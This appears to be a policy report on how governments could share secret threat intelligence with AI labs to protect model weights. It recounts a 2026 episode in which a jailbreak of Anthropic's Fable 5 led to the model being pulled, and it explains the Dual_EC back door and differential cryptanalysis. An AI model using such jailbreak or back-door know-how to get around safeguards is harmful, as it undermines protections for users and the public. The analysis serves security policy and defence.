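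The NSA has a larger role in testing the models themselves. Under section 3 of the order, its director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality and use, so a lab could try to negotiate a ban on using its model for espionage during that time. If testers found a new zero-day, the VEP should normally apply, because the government would have found the flaw itself.

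The VEP might struggle with the volume of flaws, though, since it led to only 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. If a month of testing produced even 1,000 real flaws, the board could not examine each one properly, and officials would have to sort most of them by a general rule. Sending every flaw to the vendor unless an agency objected would favor the labs, while letting agencies hold flaws until the board had time to consider them would give the agencies months of extra use.

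Little is publicly known about how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how quickly vendors have fixed them. Its future depends partly on whether Congress renews the 2015 information-sharing law. A lab with thousands of unfixed findings has to decide whether to send them in anyway, without knowing who at the NSA can read them.

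## Can a lab be protected without being told the secret?

The VEP charter lets the board do more than tell the vendor or keep quiet. The board can send certain organizations advice on reducing the harm without describing the flaw. It can also limit how US agencies use the flaw, tell US and allied government bodies about it at a classified level, or let the vendor know indirectly. Outside the charter, agencies can brief lab employees who hold clearances, filter a lab's internet traffic for known attackers, or send a friendly team to break into the lab and report how it got in.

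### What the charter allows short of disclosure

Mitigation advice would suit the firmware case well. The agency could tell labs to put their management systems on a separate network and accept logins only from a few closely guarded machines. This wouldn't look strange, because the NSA and CISA publicly recommended isolating the management network in their June 2023 guidance on protecting this kind of firmware. But the labs' engineers have probably seen that guidance already and may not have followed all of it. A private reminder would add only urgency, which the agency would have to convey without giving the reason.

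An agency could make adversaries less likely to learn of a firmware flaw by watching American hackers if it used the exploit only against its most important targets. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used a variant of an NSA tool about a year before the Shadow Brokers released it, and suggested that the group might have copied the tool during an NSA attack. But limiting the agency's use of the exploit would not protect the labs once a foreign service has its own.

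A classified notice to other governments would let the Energy Department protect its supercomputers and GCHQ protect British government networks. AI labs would benefit only if the government ran their models on its own machines. The secret could also leak from any agency that receives the notice.

The government can also warn a vendor indirectly. A contractor might report the flaw under its own name, or an official might suggest that the vendor re-examine its login code. This helps hide what the government knows, but the agency still loses its access once the flaw is fixed. If nobody tells the vendor that spies are using the flaw, it may also wait until its next scheduled update to release the fix.

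AI has made indirect notice easier to disguise. If the agency ran a commercial model on the firmware and the model found the same flaw, a contractor could truthfully report the flaw as one of thousands that AI discovered that year. The report might then wait in the same kind of queue as the Glasswing findings.

### Briefings, filters and friendly attacks

The US government has used classified briefings to deal with a firmware threat before. NPR reported in 2012 that, two years earlier, officials had given the heads of several computer companies one-day Top Secret clearances and told them that an attacker could turn their machines into "a brick". Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time of the briefing, later wrote in an email that Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had worked with the government for 18 months to secure the firmware that starts business computers. In 2013 the NSA publicly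 claimed that this work had stopped a foreign plot, though some outside researchers doubted that the danger was as great as the agency said.

Those executives could change their own products. The head of an AI lab can't rewrite a vendor's firmware, but could order staff to isolate the devices that run it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recommends a small core of cleared experts to handle dealings between the government and AI companies, with one-time briefings on the most sensitive subjects.

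Filtering lets a company benefit from secret information that none of its employees sees. Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a Department of Homeland Security program, the government gives classified signs of an attack to approved internet and security companies, which use them to block malicious traffic for their customers. In 2014 the department's inspector general found that only about 40 critical infrastructure organizations had joined, from three of the 16 sectors. The program may no longer take new customers, and CISA has published little about it in recent years.

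Since a pilot in 2020, the NSA has offered defense contractors a free filter based on DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The filter blocks lookups of addresses that the NSA or its commercial provider considers malicious. A lab with a Pentagon contract could qualify, but Anthropic may not. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes extending the NSA's industry partnerships to all frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights.

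These filters may add less protection than their secrecy suggests. In 2012, the Washington Post reported on a Carnegie Mellon study of the defense contractor pilot that preceded Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. In the firmware case, a filter could catch a foreign service's tools contacting an address the agency knew about, but it would miss an attack that stayed inside the lab's network. A block would also show the intruder that someone had identified the address, so the agency would have reason to leave out any address it knew only from its source.

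Joint exercises, which NSPM-11 suggests for partner labs, can steer a lab toward the right repair without a classified briefing. A government team that knows about the firmware flaw would break into the lab by another method, such as a stolen password, and show that it could reach the weights through the management network. It must not exploit the flaw itself, because the lab's logs would record the attack. The team's report would be true, and the repairs would also make the flaw harder to reach. But the lab may receive 40 findings and rank this one twentieth. If the team insists, with little evidence, that the lab fix it first, the lab will guess that the team is withholding something.

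The table covers each option at the point when the source has reported that a foreign service is using the flaw but has not yet named a lab.

| Option | What the lab learns | What it can do | What the foreign service could infer | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation advice | Its management network needs isolating | Isolate it and restrict logins | Little from broad changes, much from a block on one function | The flaw stays open, and an intruder may already be inside |
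| Limits on US use | Nothing | Nothing new | Nothing | The foreign service keeps its way in |
| Classified notice to governments | Nothing | Nothing new | Something, if several governments change the same system at once | Labs stay exposed, and more people know the secret |
| Indirect notice to the vendor | That a patch exists, once it is out | Install the patch | Little, since patches are routine | Labs are exposed until the patch arrives, and the agency loses its access |
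| Cleared briefing | A few employees learn of the threat and perhaps the flaw | Whatever those employees can order without explaining | Much, if several labs make the same narrow change | Someone leaks, or the work doesn't get done |
| Government-run filtering | That the filter blocked something | Investigate the machine involved | That someone knows the blocked address | The filter misses attacks that use unknown addresses or none |
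| Joint red-team exercise | How the team reached the weights | Fix the weaknesses in the team's report | Little, if such exercises are common | The flaw stays open, and the lab may fix other things first |

### Where partial protection breaks down

Suppose a lab's head of security attends a briefing on the firmware flaw, then asks the infrastructure team to disable one login function on 20,000 servers by Friday. The engineers reply that this will interrupt a training run and ask whether it can wait a month. She can't tell them about the flaw, and doing so could be a crime. Clearing the engineers would take months, and many could not qualify. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens, and considers it unrealistic to share sensitive information widely within companies that employ foreigners.

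The agency can prepare for this by also briefing an executive who can overrule the engineers, and by giving the head of security a true, unclassified reason to offer them. She could say that an outside team tested the management network and found it too open, if that had actually happened. A briefing therefore works better alongside a red-team exercise.

Advice can also reveal the flaw. In July 2008, software makers jointly released patches for a serious weakness in DNS. Dan Kaminsky, who had found it, withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate for about a month while people installed the patches. But the researchers knew roughly what the patches changed, and one of them guessed the flaw within two weeks. Working attacks followed within days. Advice to close one named login function would give a reader a similar clue, and an AI model could speed up the search. The reader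 would also have the advice before any patch existed.

Protecting only labs leaves everyone else who runs the firmware exposed. If criminals later got the exploit, they could use it against hospitals and power companies, and the public would learn that the government had warned only a few rich technology companies. The WannaCry attackers who disrupted English hospitals used an exploit that the NSA had kept for spying, so hospitals could be at risk even if, as the agency might argue, a spy service looking for model weights has little interest in them.

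A better defense of selective warnings is that a small group is less likely to leak a secret. Suppose each person who attends a briefing has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year (an invented figure). If the agency briefs three people at each of five labs, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%. If it briefs one person at each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, the chance is over 99%.

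This argument supports telling labs first, but not telling only labs. A private warning could leave hospitals worse off, because a lab's possible loss is one of the board's main reasons to report the flaw to the vendor. Once the labs have protected themselves, the agency that wants to keep the flaw can more easily argue for keeping it. The board could prevent this by setting a date for reporting the flaw when it approves the private warning.

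### Who would run a permanent channel?

A secure briefing is hard to arrange in an emergency if nobody at the lab has a clearance and the government has no suitable room nearby. Hersman, who once directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center with permanent staff, secure computers and meeting space. The government and the companies would govern it jointly. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies. She leaves open which department would house the new center.

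The companies would share suspicious usage patterns, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreigners are targeting them. They would not share identifiable user logs or proprietary information. In return, they would receive threat intelligence, mostly in tear lines or after officials had lowered its classification. Hersman wants legal protection for companies that share in good faith, partly because export control laws can make it a crime to pass on certain weapons-related findings. She would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, since other bodies already deal with cyberattacks. The center's first work would therefore do little to stop someone from stealing a lab's weights.

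Rosen and Covino would give ODNI the central role, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. ODNI would combine classified reports with what CAISI learns from companies, then send warnings to federal agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. Together with their plan to extend the NSA's partnerships, this proposal comes closest to what a lab would need in the firmware case.

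The other two proposals that Hersman cites are more modest. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discusses a point of contact for national security agencies. It also raises the more ambitious idea of an AI-focused Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) focuses mainly on what the government can learn from labs. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and preparing a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

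| Proposal | Who would run it | What labs would receive | What labs would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A new center, with government and companies sharing control | Sanitized threat intelligence, and classified briefings for a few people | Misuse patterns, capability findings, evidence of foreign targeting |
| Rosen and Covino | ODNI with CAISI, plus the NSA for threat detection | Timely warnings and help detecting intruders | Risk reports, and internal models for testing |
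| CSET | A point of contact for security agencies, or an AI-focused ISAC | Risk assessments that draw on classified data | Models for CAISI and the national laboratories to evaluate |
| CNAS | CAISI, with labs represented in the AI ISAC | A place in planning for AI incidents | Information about risks, by law if necessary |

CSET wants CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories to keep testing models against classified data on chemical and biological weapons, and it cites the National Nuclear Security Administration as an example of a working partnership. In 2025 that agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that someone might be asking a model for help with a nuclear weapon, written at a classification level that the company's technical staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for such conversations, and the government did not have to share its weapons secrets. A warning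 about a foreign spy service is harder to rewrite without revealing secrets.

The CIA or the NSA could still refuse to let a report go to a lab, no matter who runs the channel. ODNI has the best chance of overcoming a refusal, since its director already settles disputes between agencies over tear lines. CAISI has closer ties to the labs but no comparable power over an intelligence agency. Hersman would keep her center out of foreign intelligence collection and law enforcement, so its staff would have no operations to protect, but they would depend on agencies that do.

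Her design also includes firewalls to stop officials from punishing companies with the information they share. A few weeks before she published it, the government had shown why a lab might want that protection.

### The June 2026 dispute over Mythos and Fable

Anthropic and the Trump administration already distrusted each other when they clashed over access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company tried to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

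Anthropic and the government then disputed who could use Mythos. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable.

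On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but gave no further details of the threat, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

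According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It also said that if such findings were generally grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new frontier releases would stop. It said that the government had approved Fable's launch.

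The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said officials had explained the jailbreak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

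Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision, who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House did not raise this in its talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the suspicion came from a secret source, officials may have had good reason to leave it out, but Anthropic would then have spent the afternoon arguing about the wrong danger. However, the report of this suspicion rests on one unnamed person, and the group may have been the telecommunications company the two sides had already discussed.

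The technical evidence favors Anthropic, although most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. But in less than three weeks, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocked harmless requests more often too. Officials can fairly say that Anthropic could do more than it first offered.

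Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let an approved group of organizations use Mythos again on June 26. In his letter, he reserved the right to change that group "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the ban on Fable four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports with it before publishing them, and take part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Anthropic's announcement included no promise that the government would share more information in return.

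Promises made under this kind of pressure may not lead to frank reporting. A lab that finds a weakness in its own model now knows that officials could respond by ordering the model offline within hours. Its partners may also hesitate to report weaknesses. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. One person familiar with the matter told Axios they expected companies to avoid crossing the White House. That might make companies quicker to obey orders but less willing to volunteer bad news.

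Distrust would also make it harder to warn a lab about the firmware flaw. Officials who think a company is careless about who uses its models will hesitate to give it a secret that could get a source killed. A lab that gets an unexplained request from those officials may wonder whether it reflects a real threat or a political quarrel. The lab would probably still agree to isolate its management network, which costs far less than withdrawing a product, but it might refuse to let a government team test its defenses or read its logs.

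CAISI may have helped end the June dispute by giving the two sides a technical judgment to discuss. Its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. A similar team with the right clearances could read the intelligence behind a warning, inspect the lab's network, and tell the lab's executives that the request was justified without telling them why. This would work only if the agency let the team see the intelligence and the lab trusted the team's judgment.

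## What happened when governments set security requirements without giving reasons?

When a cleared team tells an executive to rebuild a network without explaining why, the executive has to decide how far to trust the government. Banks, software makers and federal agencies have faced the same decision. In four American cases since the 1970s, officials set or recommended a security measure and kept some of their reasons secret, or outsiders suspected them of doing so.

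### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted in 1977. Federal agencies had to use it for sensitive unclassified data, and banks around the world used it voluntarily.

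The government published the whole DES algorithm. It encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. In each round, eight fixed tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. But nobody published the rules IBM had used to fill in the tables, and the NSA had advised IBM on the design. Many people suspected a trap door that would let the NSA read messages. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his colleagues worked out several of the rules from the tables, but they could not tell what the rules were for, which made the tables look more suspicious.

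Seventeen years after the standard was issued, Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and IBM's other designers had known since 1974 of a powerful, then-unpublished attack called differential cryptanalysis, and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, they kept their rules for choosing the tables secret because the rules would have led other countries to the attack, which works against many ciphers.

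In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets a machine that holds the key to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. Each round mixes the same key bits, k, into both messages. When the attacker compares the two, the key bits cancel:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ. The attacker can therefore predict how a difference will change as it passes through the tables without knowing the key, and use correct predictions to deduce parts of the key. This works well if a given input difference usually produces one particular output difference. IBM's rules allowed any one output difference for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a given difference, so a prediction about a single table fails at least three times in four.

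Coppersmith calculated that the attacker's best pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. To survive the required 12 rounds, it must do this six times in a row, a chance of about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack and published it in the early 1990s, estimated that they would need about that many chosen messages, or more than a million gigabytes of text, all encrypted by the victim's own machine. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone could check his rules against the published tables, and the estimate of how many messages the attack needs came from outsiders.

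The secrecy still did some harm. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed the FEAL cipher in the 1980s, and researchers broke versions of it with differential methods. Its designers might have guarded against these methods had they known of them. IBM's secret rules also gave only partial protection against a later attack, linear cryptanalysis. Coppersmith named a stricter rule that would have worked better, which an outside reviewer might have suggested in 1977.

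The critics had guessed wrong about the tables, but they were right about the length of the key, whose weakness they could calculate. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 56-bit key takes 256 times less work to find than a 64-bit one. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, which a rich government could afford but hardly anyone else could. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation could build a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

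### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways of generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG.

This generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which one can "multiply" a point by a whole number to reach another point. Multiplying is easy, but working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and repeats three steps:

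1. It multiplies P by s and takes a new number, r, from the result.
2. It multiplies Q by r and outputs most of the digits of the result.
3. It multiplies P by r and takes its next state from the result.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that some number e must exist for which eQ = P. An attacker who knows e can take the point behind an output, rQ, and multiply it by e:

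e × rQ = r × eQ = rP

That gives the generator's next state, which determines all its later output. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but an attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses to fill them in. Nobody can feasibly calculate e from P and Q, but whoever picked the points could have chosen e first. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

Shumow and Ferguson claimed only that a back door was possible. Schneier went further that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, writing that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". A contributor to *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), a blog discussion, thought a deliberate back door unlikely. The doubters had a good argument, because the generator was about a thousand times slower than the other three in the standard, and it was hard to see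 who would use it or why the NSA would bother to sabotage it.

Users could also generate their own points, which would have made e useless to the NSA. But Koblitz and Menezes (2015) note in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that a product could get government certification for the generator only if it used the points the NSA had suggested. A vendor that wanted to sell to federal agencies therefore had a strong reason to use them.

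Before the standard came out, the Canadian company Certicom had noticed the weakness and applied for patents on ways to exploit and avoid it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page by cryptographers, concludes from the patent filings that the NSA knew of the back door by 2005 at the latest. One application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but few people noticed it.

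On September 5, 2013, the New York Times reported that files leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed the agency had put a back door in the generator. NIST soon advised people to stop using it, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), and removed it from the final revised standard in 2015. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used software toolkit. That answered the doubters' question about who would use such a slow generator. RSA did not deny the payment but denied knowingly weakening its customers' protection. Nobody outside the NSA has produced e, so the case against the agency rests on the leaked documents and circumstantial evidence.

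Koblitz and Menezes wrote that the back door suited the NSA because the generator was as strong as an honest one against everybody else, including Russia and China. That was true of the NSA's own Q, but intruders could replace it. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC with a different Q in its firewalls, and in 2012 someone tampered with the code to substitute another Q. The change let anyone who held the secret number matching the new Q read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not announce the tampering until December 2015.

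### The NSA's 2015 notice on quantum computers

In August 2015 the NSA changed its advice on protecting classified information. Since 2005 it had urged government users and their suppliers to adopt Suite B, a public set of algorithms that relied mainly on elliptic curves. It now told those who had not yet switched to avoid spending much on doing so and to prepare for algorithms that could resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both elliptic curves and RSA, the older system that many of these users still had.

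The NSA's stated reason was "continued progress in the research on quantum computing". Many cryptographers did not think this explained the timing, because nobody was close to building a large enough quantum computer and no standard replacements existed. The NSA had also dropped P-256, a popular elliptic curve, from its list without explanation, while keeping a larger curve and readmitting RSA with long keys. In *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, the cryptographer Matthew Green called the decision one of the great mysteries of 2015.

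Koblitz, who helped invent elliptic curve cryptography, and Menezes collected the competing theories. One was that the NSA could break elliptic curves and might even have promoted them for that reason. They doubted it:

- Nobody who had read the Snowden documents had reported any sign that the NSA was ahead of outside researchers on this problem.
- If the agency had found a general attack in the early 1990s, someone else would very probably have found it since.
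- The NSA's defensive branch, which first backed elliptic curves, had no record at that time of weakening standards.
- The agency would have endangered its own government by recommending a system with a flaw that foreign mathematicians could discover.

A narrower suspicion was that only certain curves were weak, because the NSA had generated the ones in the standards. Koblitz and Menezes thought this unlikely too, because the standards committee had required a procedure meant to stop the NSA from choosing curves of a special, secretly weak type. They also considered theories that involved no secret attack. The NSA might have been thinking mainly of government users, trying to mislead Russia and China, or distancing itself from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC scandal.

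A simpler explanation is that the NSA had good reason to start replacing encryption long before anyone built a quantum computer. A foreign service can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when it has one. Some government information must stay secret for decades, and replacing encryption across a government can take more than ten years.

Later events fit this explanation. NIST opened a public competition for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. The NSA has kept pressing agencies to switch. No evidence of a secret attack on elliptic curves has appeared. The NSA could still have had an additional secret reason, because it would probably have given the same public advice either way.

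### The order to remove Kaspersky software

On September 13, 2017, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus products made by Kaspersky Lab, a company based in Moscow. CISA's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find the products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. The order exempted national security systems and certain others run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

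Duke published her main reasons for the order. Antivirus software can open almost any file on a computer and send suspicious ones to its maker, and Kaspersky's servers were in Russia or accessible from there. Some of the company's officials had ties to Russian intelligence. Russian law let the security services demand the company's help and intercept its communications. The order rested on hundreds of pages of exhibits and more than a hundred pages of analysis, including an American law professor's report on Russian law. Kaspersky had more than seven weeks to respond, and its representatives met officials before Duke confirmed the order in December.

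Duke had also read intelligence reports, which went into a classified annex to the record. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) argued that the unclassified evidence was enough to justify the order, but kept the option of relying on the annex if the court disagreed.

Kaspersky Lab's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) argues that the order rested on news reports and lacked technical evidence. Jeanette Manfra, the official who had prepared the case for Duke, told a House committee in November 2017 that the government had no conclusive evidence that the company had helped anyone breach a federal system. Duke answered that Russia could misuse the software whether or not it had already done so.

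Some of what officials knew may have become public within a month of the order. The New York Times reported on October 10 that Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky's network, seen Russian government hackers using the company's software to search computers for American secrets, and then told the United States. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy, and the US government has not published evidence confirming the report. If it is accurate, officials had an obvious reason for a classified annex, since the evidence belonged to an ally and described how that ally had obtained it.

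The courts never had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. In November 2017 Congress passed a broader ban that covered all federal agencies and all of Kaspersky's products and services, and President Trump signed it in December. The company challenged the order in one suit and the law in another. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit against the order because winning it would not have helped the company, since agencies would still have had to obey the law.

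In the other suit, the company called the law an unconstitutional bill of attainder, an act by which a legislature punishes a named party without trial. Kollar-Kotelly dismissed that suit too, and the appeals court agreed with her. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge David Tatel called the law "prophylactic, not punitive" and wrote that Congress did not have to wait until a threat caused provable harm. He drew on public testimony to Congress and did not need the annex. He also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the products and that everyone else could still buy them. An order that private companies stop using a product would be harder to defend on that ground.

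Federal agencies held licenses worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the company's annual US sales, but the damage to its reputation was probably much greater. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the company from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States.

### Why outsiders were right about some cases and wrong about others

| Requirement | What outsiders could test | Could its author gain from a weakness? | What came out later |
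|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables | The tables' structure, but not its purpose | Yes, the NSA could have read messages | The tables resisted a secret attack |
| DES key | The cost of trying every key | Yes, while few others could afford the search | The NSA had pushed for a shorter key |
| Dual_EC | Whether a back door was possible, but not whether anyone held e | Yes, and the weakness would serve only the holder of e | Leaked files pointed to a deliberate back door |
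| 2015 notice | Whether quantum computers threatened the old systems, but not why the NSA acted then | Possibly, if users stayed on older systems | Nothing that contradicts the official reason |
| Kaspersky order | The public evidence, but not the annex | Hardly | Unconfirmed reports of Israeli intelligence |

The DES tables looked about as suspicious in 1977 as Dual_EC did thirty years later, because the NSA had helped with both public algorithms and both contained unexplained numbers. Shumow and Ferguson showed step by step how someone could use a back door in Dual_EC, but nobody found a comparable back door in the DES tables. A specific account of how a requirement could be abused is much better evidence than the lack of an official explanation.

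NIST could have removed most of the doubt about Q without revealing any secret by deriving it from a public phrase with a fixed procedure, so nobody could choose e beforehand. The standard already gave users such a procedure for generating their own points. DES had no equally easy solution. Publishing its design rules would have cleared IBM but also pointed to the attack, much as a lab's narrow block can point to a source.

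An agency's incentive to recommend a weak standard depends on who else could exploit the weakness. A flaw that any good mathematician might find would endanger the NSA's own government, so Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the agency would knowingly recommend a system with one. Only someone with a secret number could exploit the weakness in Dual_EC. The short DES key was close to this case for some years, because few organizations could afford to search through the possible keys.

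The Kaspersky order gave the government much less opportunity for sabotage. The NSA had a grudge against Kaspersky, which in 2015 had exposed hacking tools widely attributed to the agency, but removing the company's software from American government computers didn't help the NSA spy abroad. A ban on a product can be unfair to the seller, but it is a poor way to plant a back door as long as users can choose the replacement. A government has much more control when it orders users to adopt particular software or numbers.

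The way a secret comes out affects how people receive later advice. IBM published the DES rules only after others had rediscovered the attack, when publication did little harm and improved the standard's reputation. The Dual_EC secret came out in a leak, and people then doubted NSA advice unrelated to random numbers, including the 2015 notice.

The NSA designed two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and wanted the International Organization for Standardization to adopt them. Reuters reported in 2017 that expert delegates from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, feared the agency was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Some delegates complained that the NSA would not fully explain its design choices. In 2018 the organization declined to add the ciphers to its standard for lightweight encryption, although nobody had found a back door in either.

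## What can a security baseline for AI labs reveal, and what can it require?

Critics could study the NSA's random number generator and its two small ciphers line by line because each was a single design. A security baseline for AI labs would instead contain dozens of rules about buildings, staff, software and suppliers. Readers could compare the rules with one another, with last year's version, and with lists written by outsiders. Officials who use secret knowledge to write the rules would therefore have to consider what their choices reveal, and labs would have to wonder what the officials left out.

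### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual public starting point, sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and describes a security level (SL) to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A measure that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Storing weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
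| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Letting staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government national security staff, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts helped them estimate how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. They generally placed a defense at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it was meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for the three least capable categories of attacker (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for the two most capable (OC4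 or OC5).

Most of the attacks on RAND's list have public examples. For a few advanced ones without public evidence, RAND relied on several experts who testified that real attacks had happened. This is a simple way to get secret knowledge into a public document, because readers learn that an attack works without learning who used it or how the experts know.

RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it did not tell labs which level they needed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claimed that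 no company met even SL3. Labs have since spent heavily on security, but outsiders still can't easily check which level they have reached.

Two later projects build on these levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts them to research know-how, which a thief might learn in one conversation, and lists 44 ways to steal it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, has begun turning SL5, RAND's highest level, into detailed rules. Its March draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The acknowledgments thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they are not required to follow the draft.

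### What the government has written, and whom it binds

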